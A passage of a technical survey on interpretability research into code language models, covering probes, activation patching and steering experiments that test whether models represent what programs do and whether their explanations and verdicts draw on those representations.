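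In a version closer to this, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and made the model process a program it hadn't chosen. For the state after the last command the model had read, the three probes scored 60.5%, 79.8% and 82.5% with the original meanings. With flipped meanings they scored 59.8%, 79.5% and 82.4%, so the gap almost disappeared. With adversarial meanings they scored 51.5%, 64.7% and 77.7%. Jin and Rinard see these results as strong evidence that the model still interprets the program, but that evidence comes mostly from the adversarial comparison, which may be less fair. The model had also never seen empty final grids in training, so this test may understate what it could do with familiar input.

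The experiment also leaves out most of what makes programs hard to explain. The robot programs have no loops or conditions, so every command runs exactly once, in order. In `largest`, the line `best = item` may run many times or never, depending on the list. If the model processes the function before it is given a list, `best` has no value yet at that line, so the activations can't encode one and would have to encode a rule for how the value depends on the list.

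Jin and Rinard's model had also learned only from grids and five commands. It couldn't write English, so the experiment doesn't test whether explanations draw on such states. The result is about what next-token training can produce, and general code models need to be tested separately.

### Values in ordinary Python

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran real Python solutions to programming problems and recorded the final value of a variable in each. They then tried to read that value from the activations of four recent code models. They mainly wanted to know whether a model's activations held the right value even when its answer was wrong.

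None of the four probes clearly beat a random choice among the values visible in the prompt. There were typically about three such values, and a random choice among them would have been right about 31% of the time. For three of the models, the probes were about three times as accurate as a random choice among ten possible values. In a related test on short Python functions, probes recovered the input, which the prompt contains, at 12.7 to 16.0 times the chance rate, but the output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times.

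These results are weak evidence that the models lack the information. The test on short functions had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, far below the minimum of 40 that the researchers had set. In another of their tasks, six models had to follow a variable through a Python program, and the answer didn't appear in the text. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline. The right value was often the model's second choice, and the probes never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers.

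A probe can also fail on a model that follows programs almost perfectly. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with assignments such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`. To give the value of `w`, the model has to follow the chain back to 2. It answered more than 99.9% of such questions correctly, but linear probes recovered only 30.87% of the variables' values and the complete state of the program in only 8.90% of cases.

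The model had to answer about only one variable at a time, so it probably did not need to keep a complete table of values. It could look up the relevant value when the question came. A general model might likewise work out what `largest` returns only when the prompt requires it. In that case, a probe applied to the code before the question would find nothing.

### Types, stated and inferred

Probes of general code models have done better with more static properties. Vasson and colleagues survey several earlier studies that recovered syntax from activations, including complete syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together. Results for meaning were weaker. One 2022 study recovered syntax and naming but had more difficulty telling whether two programs were equivalent. Another found that BERT, a model trained on English text, was competitive with code models on some probes,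 so success on those probes doesn't require special knowledge of code.

A variable's type, such as integer or list, lies somewhere between syntax and behaviour. Gorgone and Carcassi probed two models from 2023, SantaCoder and CodeLlama 7B, on generated programs like this one:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The blank must be `a`, because `n` is a number and `len` needs something like a list. The code doesn't state the functions' input types, so the model has to infer them from what the functions do. The researchers saved the activations at the blank and trained separate probes for the type of `n`, the type of the result and the choice of function. They then repeated the test with names that suggest the wrong type.

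| What the probe predicts | Highest possible selectivity | CodeLlama | SantaCoder | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument | 87.5 | 84 | 85 | 61 | 76 |
| Type of the result | 87.5 | 44 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Which function fits | 50 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The argument's type, which often follows directly from how the value is written, was almost perfectly readable from the activations. The choice of function was barely readable. When the researchers added type annotations, which state each function's input type, selectivity for that choice rose to 47 for CodeLlama and 43 for SantaCoder. So the activations reflected each function's input type when the text stated it, but hardly at all when the models had to infer it from the function's code. Both models are small and old, and later ones may well do better.

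Misleading names lowered the probes' scores even though the code still determined every type. The activations therefore seem to mix what the code establishes with what the names suggest, much as the summaries of misnamed functions did. However, the probes were trained on code with neutral names, which may explain part of the drop.

### The same representation in several languages

If activations encode what a program does, they should do so similarly for Python and Java programs, and a probe trained on one language should work on the other. Gorgone and Carcassi found that such probes partly transferred. Probes trained to predict argument types from unannotated Python had a selectivity of 73 on Java for SantaCoder and 47 for CodeLlama.

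In *Beyond Syntax* (2025), North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo found that probes transferred almost perfectly between Python, Java and Go in Llama 2 7B and GPT-J 6B, with accuracies of 95% to 100%. In Pythia 2.8B, accuracy across languages ranged from 72% to 99%. They also found individual attention heads, which move information between positions, that carried a variable's type to its name in all three languages. When they switched those heads off, the accuracy of the Python-trained probes on Python code fell from 100% to between 30% and 55%.

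The types in these programs were written in the variables' declarations, so a head only had to carry the type from one position to another rather than infer it. The abstract also mentions function scope (where in a program a name is valid), but the experiments cover only types, and the authors leave other features to future work. The result is good evidence of a shared representation of declared types, which is much narrower than a shared representation of behaviour.

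Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked at single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. To measure how important a neuron n is for a programming language L, they averaged

|activation of n| × |change in the model's error per unit change in n|

over code in that language. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score there was at least 1.5 times its score in any other, and if it ranked in the top 1%.

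Switching off 315 Go neurons in Llama cut its success rate on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, whereas switching off 315 random neurons cut it only to 32.9%. About 12,000 neurons mattered in all five languages studied. Llama solved no problems in any language without them, but still solved 8% to 21% when the same number of random neurons were switched off. Writing code evidently depends on parts of the network that several languages share. Those parts don't necessarily represent what programs do, since a neuron that only helped balance brackets would also matter in every language.

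Yin and colleagues also compared the activations for pairs of programs that do the same thing. Some pairs differed only in their variable names, while others solved the same problem in different languages. The activations were most consistently similar in the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 15 in Llama and 31 to 43 in Qwen. In the same regions, a linear probe was worst at identifying each token's grammatical role. The researchers call these "concept layers" and suggest that they represent a program's logic separately from its wording.

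Such layers would be a natural place to look for a representation of behaviour, but that representation would also have to change when the behaviour does. These comparisons include no pairs in which one program finds a minimum and the other a maximum. The researchers averaged the activations over every token, which might make two such programs look almost identical. They report that the same layers can help to detect programs with equivalent behaviour. This requires some ability to tell programs apart, but separating unrelated programs is much easier than noticing one changed operator.

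### What each variable is for

A variable's role is closer to the content of an explanation than a single value is, because the role describes how the variable behaves in every run, not just one. Vasson and colleagues used eleven roles from research on how people understand programs. For example, a "stepper" goes through predictable values, and a "gatherer" accumulates a total.

The researchers used fixed rules to label the roles of variables in 126,926 real source files. A person who checked 660 variables agreed with 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned, but the rules missed about a third of the roles the person saw. They then formed 4,238 test pairs, each with one variable that had a given role and a similar one that didn't. The researchers probed five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B.

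The probes scored a variable with a given role above one without it about 91% of the time. Some of this success could come from how the code looks. For the role of `best` in `largest`, a classifier given only short strings of characters from the code reached an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes and 0.5 for guessing. This role involves a comparison followed by an assignment, a pattern that is easy to spot without knowing what it does.

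Edits to the code were a harder test. In one program, `total += result` adds each result to a running total, which makes `total` a gatherer. Changing the line to `total = result` makes the variable hold only the latest result. Across 1,698 edits that removed a role in this way, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier that saw only the text. So the activations reflect what the edit changes, somewhat more reliably than the text alone does.

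The response was often too small, though. The probes wrongly classified 68% to 71% of edited variables as still having their old role. The original and edited programs are otherwise almost identical, so the probes must be relying partly on the surrounding code. This weakness could lie in the probes as much as in the activations, because the probes were trained on pairs of variables that differed in many ways at once.

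Variable names mattered less. Replacing one with a neutral name lowered the probes' ranking scores by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, although the other names and the comments stayed in place.

The probes' scores also depended on where the researchers took the activations. At the variable's name in the edited statement, the probes scored only 50% to 59% at telling the original from the edit. The name often comes before the part of the line that determines the variable's role, and the model can't attend to later text. At the end of the statement, they scored 79% to 92%. For most tests, the researchers inserted an extra mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(total)`, and took the activations there.

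Vasson and colleagues also asked models directly whether a variable had a given role, providing the role's definition and the full code. Guessing would score 50%. After seeing eight worked examples, Gemma 3 12B answered about 66% correctly, and the larger Gemma 3 27B answered 72%. The probes averaged 83% across the five models on a different set of balanced pairs, but they had learned exactly how the researchers distinguished the roles from 5,321 labelled pairs. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the models' unfamiliarity with the definitions rather than a failure to put into words information they had.

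## Does the model use what its activations encode?

A probe can find information that the model does not use, because researchers train the probe on labelled examples and can test every layer and position to find where it works best. The model's later layers may not use the same pattern. The information may also appear too late for them to use, or something else in the prompt, such as a misleading name, may outweigh it.

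*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar case outside code, using questions about causal direction whose right answers go against common sense. Probes read the correct direction from the activations with at least 94% accuracy, yet the models did not use this information when asked for a yes or no, and confidently gave wrong answers. When they had to choose between options A and B instead, they used it and were right nearly every time.

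The researchers also intervened on 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. They replaced the activation at the last position with one from a question the model had answered correctly. This fixed 57.1% of the answers, compared with 31.0% for an activation from a random question. But they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer network, where almost no computation remains, so the new activation may just have carried over the other question's "yes" or "no".

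### What a patch can show

Activation patching tests use more directly than a probe does. Take `largest([3, 1, 2])`, which returns 1, and the corrected version with `>`, which returns 3. A researcher runs the model on both, then repeats the second run with one activation from the first in place of the original. A common way to score the result is

recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

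The source is the run that supplies the activation, and the destination is the run that receives it. m is the logit of "1" minus the logit of "3", where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A recovery of 0 means that the patch left m unchanged, and 1 means that it moved m to its value in the source run. Scores can fall outside this range because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a patch can overshoot or move m in the wrong direction.

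Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish tests of sufficiency from tests of necessity. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. The results can differ. If the behaviour depends on two activations together, restoring only one leaves the output unchanged. If either of two is enough, removing one has no effect because the other is still present. An unchanged output therefore doesn't always show that the information was elsewhere, which is how Lincroft and colleagues interpret it.

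A changed output can be ambiguous too, because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country the person leads. Patching between the two sentences can find the parts of the network that deal with the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country, since those do the same thing in both runs. A comparison of `<` with `>` would likewise miss whatever handles the loop. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) raises the same objection, that the results depend on the chosen pair and apply only to prompts like it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of score and of how to alter the prompt can change the conclusion.

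A successful patch also doesn't show that the patched part of the network computed the answer. An activation in a late layer already contains the results of earlier layers, so it may only pass on what they computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this point about copying activations from a specialised model into the model it came from. The copy may restore an ability even if the component that receives it isn't where the network implements that ability. Patching can therefore find places where information affects the output, but it doesn't reveal the whole algorithm. Researchers can strengthen the evidence by testing new prompts and by patching in unrelated activations as a control.

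### Letting the model finish without the code

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared what a probe can read from a model's activations with what the model's later layers can use. They wrote short Python programs whose result is a single digit and followed each one with an unfinished comment, `# The value of result is "`, so that the next token should be the digit. They ran both tests at every layer, on the activation at the last position of the prompt.

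The first test was a linear probe that chose among the ten digits and "none of these". The researchers call an answer "available" from the first layer at which the probe picks the right digit.

The second test, context-stripped decoding, uses the model itself in place of a probe. The researchers run the model on the comment alone, without the program. After the layer they want to test, they replace the activation at the last position with the one from the full prompt, and the remaining layers finish the run. Those layers can't look back at the program, so they have to get the answer from that one activation. The comment alone makes the model favour the digit 1, so the researchers subtract the logits z that the model produces without the patch:

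prediction = softmax(z_patched − z_unpatched)

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An answer is ready at the first layer where this prediction and the probe are both right.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model from 2024, a probe could read answers from earlier activations than the model's later layers could recover them from. The gap averaged 10.7 layers for answers that the later layers could eventually recover. Across 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it ranged from 24% to 42% of the network's depth.

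By definition, the gap is never negative, since a ready answer must also be available. When Chen and colleagues compared the two tests separately, the probe was right first, or at the same layer, in 74.2% of cases, so the usual order has exceptions. A probe might also be right at one layer by luck, which would make an answer seem available too early. Requiring two or three correct layers in a row left the average gap at around ten layers.

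As a further check, they moved activations into a slightly different prompt and let the model choose any token, not just a digit. The model wrote the right answer in 3% to 18% of cases when the activations came from before the answer was ready, and in 20% to 44% when they came from the layer where it became ready. The answer therefore becomes more usable once it is ready, although even then it failed to transfer in more than half of cases.

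### Answers that the model reaches and then loses

Chen and colleagues sorted the programs by whether the answer became ready and what happened afterwards. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the shares were:

| What the program does | Ready, and the output is right | Ready, but the output is wrong | Never ready, late layers favour one wrong digit | Never ready, no clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a value along unchanged | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
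| Does several steps of arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Chooses a branch | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Calls nested functions | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Repeats an update in a loop | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Repeats the same update without a loop | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |

(The shares leave out programs for which the probe never found the answer, at most 5.9% of any type.)

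The second column shows cases where the model reached the right answer in an earlier layer but then output a wrong one. With arithmetic, this happened more often than a correct output did. To test whether the earlier activation was still useful, the researchers mixed it back in two layers later, at a weight of 30%. This corrected an average of 47.8% of the wrong outputs, while a random digit would be right only about 10% of the time. It also made between 4% and 40% of the correct outputs wrong, depending on the type of program.

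For programs in the last column, 22% to 38% of the wrong outputs became correct when the activation from the layer where the probe first found the answer was mixed in near the end of the network. In those cases, the last layers could use the information but didn't get it in a usable form during the normal run. Most of the wrong outputs stayed wrong, so a probe can often read an answer that the model could not have used as it stood.

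Similar drops in accuracy can have different causes inside the model, which a test of outputs alone would not distinguish. Going from two to four steps of arithmetic raised the share of cases where the model reached the correct answer internally and then lost it from 25.4% to 47.5%. Nesting function calls three deep instead of one deep raised the share of cases where no answer was clearly favoured from 19.1% to 57.4%.

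The model also answered correctly for 17.7% of the programs whose answer never became ready, and did so more often when the programs were easier. In a normal run, later layers can still attend to the code, but context-stripped decoding prevents this. The method therefore misses any answer that the model computes by combining the last activation with information stored elsewhere in the prompt.

### The same computation with and without a loop

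The last two rows of the table compare programs that do exactly the same thing. In simplified form, one pair looks like this:

```python
# With a loop
x, y = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    x, y = y, x + 1

# Unrolled
x, y = 3, 4
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
```

Both versions end with `x` equal to 5. The answer became available at about the same depth in both, but it more often failed to become ready in the unrolled version. The difference in correct outputs was modest, far smaller than the sharp drop after unrolling that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported for much stronger models. This supports the suspicion that their scoring caused much of that drop.

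Chen and colleagues looked for where the two versions diverge, using pairs that update two variables, as this one does. They copied the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in layers 25 and 26 from the run on the loop into the run on the unrolled version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's logit but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs.

The control makes the first figure less impressive. It was run only at layer 26, where copying activations from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap. Copying from the matching loop at that layer closed 59.8% and corrected one output, so about half of the single-layer effect didn't depend on using the matching program. The two versions also share the same answer, so a patch this late may copy over the finished digit rather than anything about how the model processes loops. The experiment shows where the model writes the answer more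 strongly for the loop version, but doesn't explain why.

### Where a misleading word takes effect

Chen and colleagues' programs contain no misleading names. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study what happens when a program's names and comments disagree with its code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first program of each set, the names and comments fit the code. The second changes only a word, for example "even" to "odd". The third keeps the original word but changes the code, for example by replacing the `0` in a test for even numbers with `1`. Each change keeps the number of tokens the same, so token positions line up across the three programs.

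Four open models from 2023 and 2024 predicted the programs' outputs:

| Model | Words fit the code | Word changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Up to 49% of the outputs on conflicting programs matched what the words suggested. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of programs only if the conflict had misled at least one of the four models. That is a sensible way to choose programs for patching, but the error rates would be lower on a random sample of misnamed code.

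They then patched activations between the matching and conflicting programs, in both directions, one layer and one position at a time. Three kinds of position affected which answer the model preferred:

| Position | Layer where the patch worked best (median) | Recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

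The setup nearly guarantees the results in the first and last rows. Patching the changed word at layer 2 is almost the same as editing the word in the prompt, and patching the last token near the end of the network is almost the same as copying the answer. The middle row is more informative. In a typical run, only one token between the change and the answer had a recovery of at least 0.3, the researchers' cutoff.

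In one example, the changed word was "odd" and the token in between was the `0` in the test for even numbers. The code at that token is identical in both programs, yet copying its activation shifted Qwen2.5's answer towards the one the word suggested. The misleading word had evidently affected the activation at the `0`, even though it was elsewhere in the prompt. A probe at that position would therefore read a mixture of the code and the word's influence, which may be why misleading names also lowered the scores of Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes.

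The patches don't show which attention heads or multilayer perceptrons carried the word's influence to the `0`. The recovery score measures a shift in preference between two answers, which can be large even when the model's output stays the same.

### Unit tests as a statement of what the code does

Abdelsalam and colleagues also asked the models to write three unit tests for each program. This is closer to an explanation than predicting one output is, because the model chooses the inputs and states what the function should return for them. Unlike an explanation, a test can be checked just by running it. For `largest`, a model could write any of these:

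```python
assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3   # follows the name
assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 1   # follows the code
assert largest([5]) == 5         # fits both
```

When the words matched the code, 78% to 90% of the tests passed. Changing a word lowered the pass rate by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points, and changing the code lowered it by 30.3 to 43.9. Between 18% and 42% of the tests on conflicting programs checked for the behavior the words suggested. Up to 15%, like the third test above, would pass under either reading. Such tests are correct for the code, but they are as uninformative as a vague summary about how the model read the program.

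Programmers write tests to check that code does what it should, so a test that follows the function's name, such as `assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3`, would usefully expose the bug. The prompt didn't say whether the words or the code had priority. These results show which source the models followed, but a failed test isn't necessarily a misreading.

Patching gave a similar pattern to before, with one additional stage. The conflict first affected the answer at the changed word or code, then at a few tokens in the prompt, and then at tokens in the test that the model had already written, such as those in `assert compute(4) ==`. As before, the last stage was the token just before the expected value. Part of the conflict's effect on the value the model states therefore passes through the partly written test.

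### Changing the function without changing the language

The two previous studies tested whether an activation affects an answer. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models have separate representations of what a program computes, how it computes it and which language it is written in. Most of its experiments involve writing code from a description rather than reading code.

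The researchers gave models prompts that described a program, such as a Rust function that adds up the digits of a number, followed by formatting instructions that were the same for every task. As a model reads, it stores vectors at each position that later positions can access through attention. After the model had read the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to rely on what it had stored at the positions of the formatting instructions to write the right program. The strongest of 26 models could still solve many tasks this way. The researchers ran their main experiments on the best three (two versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-27B) and on RWKV-7, a model that carries information forward in a single running memory.

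They proposed that the stored state Z is roughly a sum:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Here f is the function, λ the programming language and s the strategy, which was either a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself). Z₀ is whatever all tasks share. If the formula holds, subtracting the state for "add the digits in Java" from the state for "multiply the digits in Java" cancels everything except the function:

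Z(multiply, Java, s) − Z(add, Java, s) ≈ Z_F(multiply) − Z_F(add)

Adding this difference to the state for "add the digits in Rust" should make the model write Rust code that multiplies them. Christensen and colleagues averaged such differences over several languages, leaving out the one they were testing, and used them in three ways:

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add | What the model should write |
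|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Add the digits, in Rust | The change from adding to multiplying | Multiplication in Rust |
| Installation | Rust, but no function | Multiplying | Multiplication in Rust |
| Composition | Neither | Multiplying and Rust, estimated separately | Multiplication in Rust |

An attempt succeeded only if the program passed six unit tests. Edits estimated from other languages generally worked almost as well as those estimated from the same language. Setting the function and language together was also reliable, but setting the strategy as well was much harder. The edits had no such effect on Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

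The researchers ran the same three tests on small transformers they had trained on artificial languages. A model that could attend only to the last eight positions passed nearly all of them, including 99% of composition tests. A model with unrestricted attention predicted its training data equally well but passed only 9% of composition tests. It could always attend to the description, so storing a summary later in the prompt was less useful.

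The main experiments used only four functions, all of which process the digits of a number. An edit that turns adding into multiplying could leave most of the program unchanged. A harder test used changes such as squaring or doubling the result. The researchers estimated each change from other functions, languages and wordings, then applied it to a function left out of the estimate. This worked in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV-7, 88 for Qwen3.6, and 71 and 48 for the two Gemma models. No control edit produced the right program. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the change appeared in the program but was applied incorrectly.

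The sum is only an approximation. In one case, the researchers took the edit for "use a loop" from Haskell and applied it to a Java task. Gemma wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell than the plain loop it wrote when asked for one directly. The strategy part of the state evidently included some information about the language. The method also worked less well when the descriptions were worded differently, and it mostly failed on Mistral-Small-3.2. Mistral may still have such representations somewhere other than the end of the prompt.

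### From reading one program to writing another

In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed a model a single program, such as one that counts the distinct digits in a number, followed by a request to write the same function again. They copied the state from the 39 tokens of that request into a second prompt with no example, then asked for the program in another language. Anything the model knew about the function therefore had to come from the copied state.

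The researchers used a state only if the model could still write the function after losing access to the example, which was true in 49% of cases for Qwen3.6 and 72% to 85% for the other models. In those cases, the copied state led to a correct program 93% to 100% of the time, and no model succeeded without it.

For a familiar function, the state might contain little more than a label such as "count distinct digits", so the researchers included less familiar functions, such as one that adds 1 to each digit before summing. Gemma-4-31B wrote this function correctly in 42 of 50 cases when given a state from a single program. But when given the average of states from programs in several languages, it left out the step of adding 1 and wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages. The other three models kept that step in at least nine of the ten languages.

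This is good evidence that some models can turn a program they read into a state that reflects what it computes, and can then use that state to write new code when the original is hidden. When the researchers hid the original, Gemma-4-31B wrote a correct program in 31 of 40 cases and never reproduced the original text. When it could still see the original, it copied it word for word in 39 of 40 cases. Copying was a reasonable response to a request to write the same function again, but it didn't require the model to represent what the function does. A model explaining code it can still see could take a similar shortcut.

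## Does the explanation itself draw on that representation?

While writing an explanation, a model can attend to the program in its prompt again at every token, so it is hard to tell where a correct explanation comes from. Suppose a model correctly predicts that `largest([3, 1, 2])` returns 1 and correctly writes that the function returns the smallest item. The prediction might come from activations that track `best` through the loop, and the explanation from the comparison `item < best`, which often appears in code that finds a minimum. In that case, editing the activations to destroy the tracked value would leave the explanation unchanged.

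A wrong prediction and a wrong explanation can also agree without showing much about whether the explanation draws on the model's representation of the program. If a model predicts that a function will return 3 and writes that it "returns the largest item", the two are consistent, but the model may have relied on the function's name for both.

A direct test would change how the model represents the program's behaviour, leave the program's text unchanged, and check whether the explanation changes to match. No study published since mid-2025 appears to have run this test on free-text explanations of code. Several have run part of it, or a similar test outside code.

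### Changing a state or just changing an answer

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show what it takes to change a represented state in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. In one version, the states correspond to the eight ways a square can sit after being turned or flipped over. The result depends on the order of the turns and flips, so the model has to follow that order.

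The researchers left the model's text unchanged but edited the activations at the position where it recorded part of the current state, shifting them towards those typical of a different state. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to work from rather than a finished answer.

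They compared this with a common form of steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations to push a model towards some behaviour. In another version of the task, steering produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, but at most 13.4% of the steering edit lay in the part of the activations that the researchers had identified as holding the state. Later layers might have converted the rest into the right form, but the changed output doesn't show that they did.

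This task suggests a standard for `largest`, although it didn't involve program code or require the model to explain anything. If an edit makes the model write "largest" where it had written "smallest", the edit may only have made that word more likely. The evidence would be more convincing if the same edit also changed the model's predicted output for [3, 1, 2] from 1 to 3, and for [8, 5] from 5 to 8.

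### Steering what a model reports about bugs

The closest experiment on code concerns bug reports. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether C++ contest solutions contained a bug. They kept the programs on which the model was more than 90% confident and subtracted its average activation for "no bug" from its average activation for "bug". They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations while it did other tasks.

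The model's counts of different kinds of issues in a program changed with the strength of the steering. When the model had to find and fix bugs, steering away from "bug" stopped it from making any changes. In the relevant layers, the steering direction was no closer than a random vector to the direction that separates the two answer tokens, so it represented more than the word "yes".

However, the researchers built this direction from the model's own opinions, which were often wrong. When the unsteered model tried to fix one bug at a time, using its most likely output, each edit broke a working program 42% to 44% of the time and repaired a faulty one at most 4% of the time. Its reports of nonexistent bugs may therefore be false but grounded, in that they follow a mistaken representation.

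Wang-Lin and colleagues counted the reported issues but didn't score whether they were correct. When they steered the model towards "bug", it more often tried to replace lines that weren't in the file. This suggests that steering made the model more likely to report faults in general, without changing its representation of anything specific in the program.

Rong and colleagues describe a single case in which steering a model's attention improved its written analysis of code. An obfuscated C program copies 24 characters into a space for 16. Without steering, Qwen3-Coder-30B noticed a memory problem but counted 28 characters and gave a generic account of a crash. With its attention steered towards the relevant statements, it gave both sizes correctly, traced the copying loop to the first write past the end, and found a second such write. But the steering only redirects attention, so the analysis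 may have improved because the model read the code better, rather than because it drew on anything it had already represented about the code.

### Swapping the state behind a verdict

A one-word verdict on whether code is correct is much simpler than an explanation, so it is easier to trace to a model's activations. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, studied such verdicts from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote solutions to programming problems and then judged them with a "Yes" or "No", without reasoning first. The verdicts had a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

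The researchers used an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching that copies only a small part of an activation. A source run again supplies the new values, and a base run receives them:

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and R contains six directions. The formula replaces the base activation's components along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the base run gives the source's verdict.

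Suppose the base run contains the corrected `largest` and outputs "Yes", while the source run contains a faulty sorting function and outputs "No". After the swap, the model should output "No" for the corrected `largest`, even though the function's text hasn't changed. In Qwen3-Coder's later layers, such swaps produced the intended answer 95% of the time on pairs held out from training.

This is good evidence that a small part of the activations controls what the model says about the code. But only the "No" moves from the sorting function to `largest`, since the reason for rejecting one program would make no sense for the other.

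To find out whether this part of the activations also shows when a verdict is right, Campos and colleagues trained several predictors on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another. Each score in the table is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen right verdict above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the predictor uses | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
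|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| A probe on the whole activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| A probe on the six directions | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| How consistently the verdict transfers to 16 other programs | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the six directions remained informative in a new language, and random sets of six directions did much worse. For gpt-oss, neither method based on the intervention significantly outperformed the best alternative. No predictor of verdicts transferred reliably in either direction between contest problems and a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries.

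In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but a probe on the same directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. A state can therefore control a model's statement about code while carrying almost no information about whether that statement is true.

These signals also may not depend much on the particular program. A probe on Qwen3-Coder's activations before it had written any code scored 0.891 at predicting whether the program would pass its tests. A probe on its activations while it judged the finished program scored 0.886. Both probes may largely have detected which problems are difficult for the model.

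The study intervenes on activations and involves real code, but it scores only one word. Even Abdelsalam and colleagues' patches to unit-test assertions targeted a more specific claim, the value a function should return.

### Do the reasons in an explanation affect the answer?

Outside code, researchers have tested whether the reasons that a model gives play a part in its answer. In *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026), a second model extracts the concepts that an explanation names as reasons. The researchers then test each concept inside the model that gave the answer. An explanation's score is the share of its p named concepts that turn out to be important:

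F = (1/p) · (number of named concepts with a positive importance score)

The method has two versions, and only one tests causes. For news articles and legal documents that models had to classify, the researchers found a direction c for each concept by comparing activations on texts with and without it. They then erased more and more of that direction,

h ← h − λc, with λ going from 0 to 1

and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. The slope of that change is the importance score, or zero if the effect isn't statistically significant. (As printed, a positive slope would mean that erasing a concept makes the answer more likely, so the intended sign is presumably the reverse.) On news articles that the models classified correctly, the average score was 54.6% for Gemma 2 2B, 96.0% for the 9B version and 74.0% for the 27B version.

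The other version uses questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. A model can answer "Sweden" by first identifying the director, Ingmar Bergman. If its explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers translate activations from the first step into words and check whether his name appears. Between 48% and 69% of explanations of correct answers passed this check. This shows that the activations contained the name, but not that the model used it to reach the answer.

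Even the erasure test doesn't show where the explanation came from. If an explanation mentions a concept and erasing that concept from the representation changes the answer, the model might still have taken the concept for its explanation from the article in the prompt. To show that the explanation draws on the representation, the researchers would have to erase the concept and check whether the model stops mentioning it.

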